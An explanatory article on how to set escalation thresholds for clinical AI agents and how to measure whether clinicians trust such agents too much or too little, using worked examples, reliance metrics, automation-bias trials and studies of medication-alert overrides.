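# Calibrating clinician trust and setting escalation thresholds in clinical AI systems

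## What are a clinical AI agent, an escalation threshold and calibrated trust?

A clinical AI agent is software that carries out several steps of a clinical task, such as gathering data from a patient's record, proposing an action and sometimes executing it. No agent is always right, so each deployment needs a way to escalate some cases, which means the agent stops and hands the case to a clinician instead of completing it. The escalation threshold is the score cutoff or rule that determines which cases are escalated. Whether escalation protects patients then depends on the clinician who receives the case, who may follow the agent's proposal when it is wrong or discard it when it is right. Calibrated trust is trust that matches the agent's reliability on the kind of case at hand.

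Older decision-support software gave one output at a time, such as a drug-interaction alert or a risk score. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), give the example of an agent tasked with optimising a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule, work that used to take several systems or a person. They distinguish firmly between recommending and executing, and want explicit human approval for any high-impact action. Ardic (2026) adds that human oversight is a safeguard for deployment, not one of the agent's own capabilities.

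Few of these systems have published evidence from live care. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to December 2025 for agents that combine a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) with planning, memory and the use of outside tools. It found 43 studies, most of them simulations or laboratory work. Few were clinical pilots, and the studies rarely reported safety or patient outcomes. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) graded 29 agents, some of them for billing or research, on a scale from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a randomised or quasi-experimental study of outcomes that matter to patients). Twenty were graded E0 and nine E1, which covers simulation and early observation. None reached E2, the first level that requires a prospective comparison in a working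 clinic. Anyone setting a threshold for a live agent in 2026 therefore has to rely on research on simpler tools and from other industries.

### One prescription renewal, three arrangements

In an invented example, a patient who has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, at the same dose for three years asks for a renewal. Another clinic has just started him on tramadol, a painkiller that can interact dangerously with sertraline, and the tramadol is not yet in his record.

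In an advisory arrangement, the agent reads the record and recommends renewal to the physician, who still has to write the prescription herself. While doing so, she asks the patient whether he takes anything new, hears about the tramadol and calls the other clinic. The agent's wrong advice does no harm, but it also saves her very little time.

In an authorising arrangement, the agent fills in the prescription and places it in the clinician's queue for her signature. She can accept the proposed action by letting it stand, or override it by rejecting or changing it. She can still ask about other medicines, but asking is now extra work, and forty more drafts may be waiting. Every case leaves a record of her decision. This is the simplest form of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a clinician must approve some or all of the system's actions before they take effect.

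In an exceptions-only arrangement, the agent sends prescriptions to the pharmacy itself, and the physician sees only the cases it escalates. If the patient mentions tramadol when the agent asks about other medicines, an interaction rule stops the renewal and sends it to the physician. If he forgets to mention it, the renewal goes out without a physician seeing it, though a pharmacist might still catch the interaction.

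Formal scales of clinical autonomy make finer distinctions, but these three differ in what matters most for measurement, which is which cases a clinician sees and when. A deployment can also move from one to another. Utah has let the company Doctronic test an agent that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). That phase covers 250 patients. For the next 1,000, physicians are to review each decision retrospectively, the pharmacy-benefit company Healthesystems reports, so a clinician still reads every case but can no longer stop the prescription by declining to sign it.

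### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Most research on trust in machines starts from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which discusses two opposite failures that human-factors researchers call misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused automation when they relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

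Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what a clinician does with the system's output. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect whether trust leads to reliance. A physician who distrusts the renewal agent may still sign its drafts at the end of a long clinic, and one who trusts it may write her own prescriptions because opening the draft takes longer. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of clinicians' decisions, which is itself an uncertain guide to what they believe.

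Three properties describe how well a person's trust fits a system. Calibration is how well trust matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Resolution is how sensitive trust is to differences in capability. A physician whose trust has poor resolution trusts an agent that is right 70 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. In the renewal example, a physician with highly specific trust would rely on the agent to spot a missed check-up but doubt its list of current medicines, and would adjust again after a software update. A physician who trusts the agent moderately on everything may look well calibrated on average, yet trust it too much on interactions and too little on doses.

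Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, apply this account to medicine. They plot perceived trustworthiness against actual trustworthiness, each from 0 to 1, and calibrated trust is the diagonal, where the two are equal. They place medication alerts that clinicians override because so many are irrelevant below the diagonal, and radiologists who rely too heavily on software that marks suspicious areas on scans above it. The corresponding behaviours are under-reliance (rejecting the system when it is right) and over-reliance (following it when it is wrong).

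Trust is hard to calibrate in the first months of a deployment because clinicians have hardly any track record to judge by. Lee and See distinguish trust based on performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for), and note that early trust can rest mainly on purpose. Clinicians may therefore rely heavily on the vendor's description until they have more experience with the system. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust, and to show users the system's past performance.

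Model calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If an agent assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 200 renewals, about 180 of them should be right. A clinician's trust can be well calibrated even when the model is not. For example, a physician who has learned that an agent's scores run too high can allow for that when deciding how much to trust it. Well-calibrated scores also don't help clinicians who never see them.

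Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, show how a model's calibration can fail. Their agent questioned simulated patients in 551 cases built from hospital records and named the right diagnosis in 90.6 per cent. When the researchers withheld the initial history from the software playing the patient, its answers became unreliable and the agent's accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent. On the pneumonia cases, two of the confidence measures rose as accuracy fell, and both stayed above 0.90. These were the probability that the model assigned to its diagnosis and the certainty of the language in its reasoning. An escalation threshold on either measure would have let through more of the wrong answers when the evidence was weaker.

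### Counting escalations

An escalation threshold can be a rule or a number. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah uses rules: the agent must escalate when a patient describes concerning symptoms, when the agent detects a possible drug interaction or when there is any other safety flag. With a numerical threshold, the agent might complete a case only if its confidence score is at least 0.90.

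Suppose an agent in an exceptions-only arrangement handles 100 invented renewal requests. An expert panel later judges every request and counts it as needing a clinician if the agent's own decision would have been wrong. The panel's judgment is the reference standard, which is the judgment or outcome used to determine whether a decision is right or wrong.

| | Escalated | Completed by the agent | Total |
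|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a clinician | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did not need one | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The autonomous share is the fraction of all cases that the system completes without a clinician's review, here 70 of 100, or 70 per cent. Escalation precision is the share of escalated cases that needed a clinician, here 16 of 30, or 53 per cent. Escalation sensitivity is the share of cases needing a clinician that the system escalated, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. A stricter threshold might escalate 50 cases and catch 19 of the 20 that needed a clinician. Sensitivity would rise to 95 per cent, while precision would drop to 38 per cent and the autonomous share to 50 per cent.

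Any clinic can count its autonomous share from the system's log and estimate precision by closely reviewing the escalated cases. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on the four failures among the 70 completed requests, which nobody in the clinic has reviewed.

All three measures can be calculated on a benchmark, because the correct answers are known in advance. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 551 cases five times and scored how closely the five diagnoses agreed. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 272 cases, three of which it got wrong, and deferred 279, of which it got 49 wrong and 230 right. That gives an autonomous share of 49 per cent, a sensitivity of 94 per cent and a precision of about 18 per cent, which means that more than four in five escalations would have sent a clinician a correct diagnosis. Whether this threshold is acceptable depends on the burden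 of a review and the harm of a missed error, which the benchmark does not measure.

Even these counts can be wrong where the reference standard is wrong. In one case the agent kept diagnosing epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fat on the bowel wall, and the radiology report agreed. The record listed diverticulitis because the coding system had no code for the rarer condition, so the benchmark scored the agent as wrong.

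### The loop between trust and threshold

The escalation threshold and clinicians' trust are hard to settle separately. The threshold determines which cases clinicians see, and those cases shape their trust. Institutions then use the clinicians' decisions as evidence for moving the threshold.

In the example of the 100 renewals, suppose physicians see the agent's proposal with each escalated case and judge the agent only by those cases. The proposal is wrong in 16 of the 30 requests they see, so the agent seems to fail more than half the time. Yet it is right in 80 of the 100 requests overall, and in 66 of the 70 that nobody sees. Now suppose the managers loosen the threshold to save time, so that only the ten least certain requests are escalated, and the proposal is wrong in eight of them. The agent has not changed, but to the physicians it seems much worse, and their higher override rate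 would seem to confirm this.

Trust also takes time to move. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how operators' trust changes after a fault, and that the time-series model accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in their overall patterns of reliance. In the simplest equation of that type, trust *T* moves towards the performance that the operator observes, *P*, with a time constant *τ*:

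d*T*/d*t* = (*P* − *T*) / *τ*

In a clinic with an agent, *P* depends on both the threshold and the software. If trust takes two months to settle and managers revise the threshold every month, they will be reviewing clinicians' decisions that were influenced by an earlier setting. The value of *τ* for physicians is an open question because much of the evidence behind the equation comes from simulated industrial plants.

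The loop can operate even when nobody changes the threshold. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* (Nilsen, Hald and Neher, 2026) points out that changes in patients, workflows or coding can degrade a system whose software stays fixed. Xu and colleagues cite a widely used sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43 per cent across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. A sudden change in alert volume gives clinicians new reasons to revise their trust, for better or worse.

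Excess trust can do more damage because it makes errors harder to notice. Lee and See note that people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Suppose the physicians in the invented clinic become less careful and approve six of the 16 wrong proposals. The log now shows ten overrides in 30 escalations. If managers treat every acceptance as proof that the case did not need a clinician, they will calculate a precision of 33 per cent instead of the true 53 per cent, conclude that the agent is too cautious, and loosen the threshold. More wrong renewals will then go out without review. Avoiding this requires a reference standard independent of the physicians' decisions, such as the judgements of a second clinician who reviews a sample of both escalated and completed requests without knowing what the first one decided.

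## How can one tell whether clinicians trust an AI too much or too little?

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they measure reliance, which is whether clinicians follow an AI's output. They use an independent reference standard to determine which outputs were right. Each decision then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the clinician followed the output and whether it was right.

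| | Clinician follows | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | *a*: correct reliance | *b*: under-reliance |
| AI wrong | *c*: over-reliance | *d*: correct rejection |

Each letter stands for a number of cases, which gives two rates:

Over-reliance rate = *c* / (*c* + *d*)

Under-reliance rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Two rates measure this: the over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a clinician follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right outputs that she rejects. A clinician who accepts half of all outputs at random scores 50 per cent on both, so the same person can trust an AI too much and too little. To keep both rates low, she has to judge which outputs are right rather than trust them all equally.

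### Why agreement rates mislead

The agreement rate is the share of an AI's outputs that a clinician accepts. Any clinic can calculate it from a log without deciding who was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. Eight of the experiments reported agreement, although it doesn't account for whether the advice was correct.

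Suppose two physicians, Dr Ames and Dr Bell, each review 100 AI outputs, 90 of which are right. Dr Ames accepts all 100. Dr Bell accepts 85 of the right outputs and three of the wrong ones. Assume for now that rejecting a wrong output always leads to the correct decision and rejecting a right one always leads to an error.

| | Dr Ames | Dr Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 90 | 90 | 85 |
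| Wrong outputs accepted, of 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 88% |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 5.6% |
| Correct final decisions | 90 | 92 |

Dr Bell agrees with the AI less often and makes better decisions, but a lower agreement rate is not a sign of better decisions either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the range of decision accuracy that is possible at any given agreement rate. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a physician agrees with it in 88, she could be right in anywhere from 78 to 98 cases. She is right in 98 if her 12 rejections include all ten of the AI's wrong outputs, and in 78 if she rejects only correct ones.

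They also work out what happens when a clinician cannot tell right from wrong outputs at all. If she accepts a share *A* of them and the AI is right with probability *p*, her expected accuracy is:

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

For *A* = 0.88 and *p* = 0.90, that comes to 80.4 per cent, below the 90 per cent that Dr Ames achieves with no effort. Overriding more often makes a clinician's decisions worse unless she picks the right cases. If her agreement rate is below 2*p* − 1, which is 80 per cent here, she can't beat the AI however well she picks.

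An agreement rate equal to the AI's accuracy is weak evidence that clinicians trust it appropriately. A physician who accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one will have this rate, but others can have it too. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A physician who accepts 80 of the right outputs and all ten wrong ones also agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, but is right in only 80 cases.

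The arithmetic assumes decisions with only two options, such as renewing a prescription or not. With doses or diagnoses, a physician can reject a wrong output and still choose a wrong answer. If Dr Bell had found the correct alternative for only four of the seven wrong outputs she rejected, she would have been right in 89 cases, one fewer than Dr Ames. Rejecting a right output can be harmless if the physician chooses an equally good treatment. An evaluation therefore has to score the final decision as well as the AI's output.

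A more practical problem is that the AI may make too few errors to measure over-reliance precisely. Dr Bell's over-reliance rate of 30 per cent is based on ten wrong outputs, and an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for three out of ten runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Collecting enough errors takes longer with a more accurate AI. At 99 per cent accuracy, a clinic would need about 1,000 cases to see ten errors. Experimenters avoid this wait by planting errors in the AI's output.

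### Comparing decisions before and after advice

Even a complete two-by-two table leaves out what the clinician would have done alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record this by asking people to decide, then showing them the advice and asking them to decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision differed from the advice, because when the two match, nobody can tell reliance from coincidence. The remaining cases give two measures:

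Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong decision to right advice / all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues call this pair of scores the "appropriateness of reliance". A person who scores 1 on both accepts every useful correction and rejects every harmful one.

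To see what the measures add, suppose a third physician, Dr Cole, accepts as many right outputs and as many wrong ones as Dr Bell. Their two-by-two tables are identical even though their first decisions differed.

| | Dr Bell | Dr Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions before advice | 83 | 95 |
| Switches to right advice after a wrong first decision | 10 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 67% | 0% |
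| Right first decisions kept against wrong advice | 7 of 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 88% | 70% |
| Correct decisions after advice | 92 | 92 |

With the AI, Dr Bell made nine more correct decisions and Dr Cole made three fewer. Dr Bell's over-reliance also looks less serious now. Two of the three wrong outputs she accepted matched mistakes she had already made, so the AI misled her only once.

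Ignoring those two cases is debatable. An AI that confirms a physician's mistake may stop her from checking further, and Schemmer and colleagues' measures would miss that harm. Cabitza and colleagues' approach counts such cases as detrimental reliance, according to Raees and Papangelis. Of the 22 experiments in their review, ten used the plain two-by-two approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' and two used Cabitza and colleagues'. These differences make results hard to compare across studies.

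Like agreement rates, simpler before-and-after measures don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. The switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer, counts good and bad switches alike. It is 11 of 23 for Dr Bell and three of 15 for Dr Cole. For numerical decisions such as doses, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer. A physician who planned 50 mg, saw a suggestion of 100 mg and settled on 75 mg has moved halfway, whether or not 100 mg was safe.

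Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workflows have no independent human decision before the AI's, and that people may cling to their first answer. Asking first can also change the behaviour being measured. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, cite experiments in which people over-relied on the AI's advice less when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it. A physician with forty renewal drafts in her queue would also lose most of the time the agent saves if she had to decide each one first. A clinic could ask for first decisions on a random sample of cases, but the results might make its clinicians look more careful than they usually are.

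### Why a trust questionnaire is a weak substitute

Questionnaires are cheaper than measuring behaviour, but they may miss changes in it. Schemmer and colleagues collected both kinds of data in one experiment. They asked 200 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the 16 reviews. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent without these explanations and 38.9 per cent with them, while relative self-reliance hardly differed. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. From the questionnaire alone, a manager would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. However, the difference in behaviour was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and judging hotel reviews is very different from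 clinical work.

Trust scores are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in the AI and more intention to rely on it followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would not show that their trust was calibrated, because following advice more often is good only if the advice is right.

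Questionnaires measure trust in the system as a whole, but over-reliance and under-reliance happen case by case. Checklists for observing clinical teams don't yet fill this gap. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) note that established checklists assess how people work with other people and don't capture trust calibration or the quality of overrides.

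### How often do physicians follow wrong advice?

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from people outside medicine. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices. In a few trials, researchers have planted errors in advice to physicians.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026). Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

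The researchers gave 22 physicians unmodified recommendations and gave the other 22 recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The cases came in random order to prevent physicians from detecting a pattern. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

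Physicians with unmodified advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with advice containing planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1 per cent with planted errors, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the averages may include physicians who never saw a planted error.

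These scores allow a rough estimate of over-reliance, though they don't measure it directly. If physicians in the error group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, their first-choice diagnosis would have been wrong in about 38 per cent of the three cases with flawed advice, compared with 9.5 per cent in the other group.

Over-reliance may not explain all of that difference. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored it might still have scored lower, because she lacked the correct recommendation that helped the other group. The trial could have separated this effect from over-reliance by including a third group without AI advice, or by recording every physician's decision before showing the advice. Because everyone had taken the training, the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not whether the training helped.

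The error rate also matters, because physicians may be more guarded with advice that is wrong in half of all cases than with an agent that has been right for months. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that came closer to the second situation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

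| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is far larger than in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The run of correct suggestions may have made the radiologists less careful, and they were given a suggestion for every image, whereas the physicians in that trial saw the AI's advice only if they chose to look at it. The tasks also differ too much to combine the two results into a single rate at which physicians follow wrong advice. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced rated more than half of these images incorrectly.

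*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that experience mattered. A model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased output markedly reduced the improvement. Less experienced physicians, who benefit most from good advice, may also be harmed most by bad advice.

Researchers are still studying the problem with newer models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues repeated the design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases, to test a warning cue. The cue raised scores by 7.6 points. Both groups saw the errors, so the result is better evidence of the cue's effect than of how much harm wrong advice does.

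Most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the most reassuring result, which comes from a randomised trial in real consultations. The chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. If physicians had been copying its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians who worked without it. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. The two groups of physicians also did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

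This is good evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's output wholesale. But the analysis did not test what they did when the chatbot was wrong, and comparing notes would have given the same result if physicians had ignored the chatbot entirely, even when it was right.

### Do clinicians judge agents better than other AI?

An AI agent can show the searches and calculations behind its proposal, which might help a physician catch its mistakes. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested this with three physicians and 315 cases with images, mostly from medical examinations and textbooks. They compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools, and also the older GPT-4o, which answered without showing its reasoning. In one case, a woman with asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. The o3 version without tools recommended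 adenosine, the usual first treatment. The version with tools searched the guidelines, found that adenosine is unsafe in asthma and changed its answer to verapamil, which was correct.

Physicians preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 84.1 per cent of cases. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a first-place ranking as trust and a lower one as distrust, then compared these rankings with whether each answer was correct.

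| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Under-reliance: right answers not ranked first | 4.6% | 52.9% |

Much of the very large difference in under-reliance may come from the ranking, because only one answer per case can come first. If both versions of o3 were right, at least one had to count as distrusted, even if the physician would have been happy to use either. Physicians tended to prefer the agentic version, so the other version was more often counted as distrusted. The ranking can also overstate over-reliance. When all three answers are wrong, one still has to come first and counts as over-reliance, although the physician might have rejected all three in practice.

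The agentic version was right in only 34.9 per cent of cases, as judged by another AI model that checked its answers against the reference. The 3.5-point gap in over-reliance is small enough to be due to chance. Yan and colleagues' significance test combined both kinds of error, so its result came mainly from the large gap in under-reliance.

The study therefore shows that three physicians preferred the agentic answers, perhaps with good reason, since those answers were right more often. To show that physicians rely on agents more appropriately, a study would need to have them make their own decisions with one system's advice in front of them and the freedom to reject it.

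### Signs of under-reliance

These trials focus mostly on wrong advice, but ignoring correct advice can also harm patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

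This pattern fits under-reliance, since the physicians had access to better answers and gained almost nothing. But total scores do not show whether the physicians saw right answers and rejected them. They may instead have written poor prompts and never got the answers the model could have given. Relative AI reliance would separate these explanations, because it counts only cases in which the physician was wrong at first and then saw correct advice.

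All of these measures also assume that the AI gives an output which a clinician can follow or reject. Karraz and Shahin describe a form of reliance that involves no such output. They call it AI omission trust, the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. In their thought experiment, software that detects 95 per cent of lung nodules on chest X-rays reports no findings for a patient whose nodule is among the other 5 per cent, and the radiologist looks less carefully as a result. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on how often it happens. A physician who assumes that any renewal the agent did not escalate is fine would be showing the same tendency. To include these cases in the two-by-two table, a clinic would have to count each absence of an alert as a recommendation to do nothing, and check a sample of the patients the agent did not flag.

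## What do overrides and acceptances reveal?

Most clinics will not run a trial with planted errors in their first months with an agent. They will have a log that shows whether the clinician accepted or overrode each proposal, but not why.

Suppose the agent drafts a renewal of sertraline and the physician cancels it. The draft may be wrong because the patient now takes tramadol. It may be right but late, because the physician already renewed the prescription by phone that morning. The patient may have told her he wants to stop the drug, or she may always write 90-day supplies when the agent drafts 30. Even the tramadol case is ambiguous if the record didn't mention tramadol, since the draft was reasonable without that information. An institution testing how well the agent uses the record could count the draft as right, but one setting an escalation threshold should count it as wrong, because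 the patient needed a clinician whether or not the record mentioned tramadol.

A clinician who signs a draft may have checked it and agreed, may not have read it, or may disagree too mildly to change it. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit a drafted answer directly, they changed only 34 of the 144. One of them left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he tells his own patients to wait two weeks. He explained that he "didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong," but a log would record his decision as agreement.

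### What medication alerts taught

Most of the older evidence on overrides comes from alerts in prescribing software, where an override means that the prescriber keeps the order the alert warned about. Overrides are common. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in England overriding 69 per cent of 199 alerts.

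Someone has to read the patients' records to find out whether overrides are justified, and two studies did this. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary care from 2009 to 2011, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs and kidney function over three years.

| | Drug-interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
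|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Override rate | 60% | 78.2% |
| Overrides reviewed | 496 | 289 |
| Appropriate, of those reviewed | 68.2% | 29.4% |

The override rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but most of the reviewed overrides were appropriate in the interaction study and inappropriate in the kidney study. Applying those results to all overrides would mean that prescribers wrongly overrode about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts, but the reviewed samples probably weren't representative. The interaction study took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and the kidney study's sample came from only 35 prescribers.

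Many of the appropriate kidney overrides involved patients whose kidney function had only temporarily dipped below the cutoff for a drug. The alerts applied their rule correctly, but to a reading that didn't reflect the patient's usual kidney function. About a fifth of the inappropriate interaction overrides put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, which is also the danger of combining sertraline with tramadol.

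Both studies judged only overrides, so they don't show how many acceptances were mistakes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* sampled both overrides and acceptances of 20 alerts that physicians often overrode. The log alone was misleading, because many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later prescribed the same drug again. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

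### Confirmed, dismissed or unanswered

Some alerts don't force a response, so a log can contain unanswered alerts as well as overrides and acceptances. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians can confirm its alerts, dismiss them, or leave them unanswered. One 285-bed hospital had used TREWS in its emergency department for 11 months, in place of a simpler pop-up alert, when the interviews in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* began in October 2018.

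Later outcome studies were encouraging. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes one that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* cites a 2022 study in which patients also received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

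But clinicians chose which alerts to answer, so these figures don't isolate the effect of responding. They may have responded fastest on wards with staff to spare, or to patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in Thailand of a different machine-learning alert. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with around 60 per cent under standard care.

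A physician may also accept an alert that comes too late to help, such as one about a patient she is already treating. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses a sepsis model sold by Epic, an electronic health records company. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but the figure fell to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

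Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The log doesn't show whether anyone read the other 87 per cent and judged them wrong, so the low rate may not mean that staff relied on the model too little. According to the article that reports the figure, alert fatigue and workload were as much to blame as the model.

### When clinicians keep part of a draft

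Clinicians can keep some of a drafted message and rewrite the rest, so the acceptance rate depends on what counts as acceptance. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58 per cent of cases, but kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 227 replies, or 25 per cent of the total.

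*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers often use edit distance, which measures how much text a clinician changed. It is a poor indicator of how clinically important the changes are. In one example from the Dutch study, the draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a stomach virus before sending a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added a sympathetic opening and good wishes. The friendly sentences account for far more of the edit distance than the change in medical advice.

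Fewer edits don't necessarily mean a better draft, either. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays. On average, they edited 31.5 per cent of the AI-written text and 44.8 per cent of the physician-written text. According to the study, these findings suggest the AI versions were of higher quality. That may be true, but polished writing can also make errors easier to miss.

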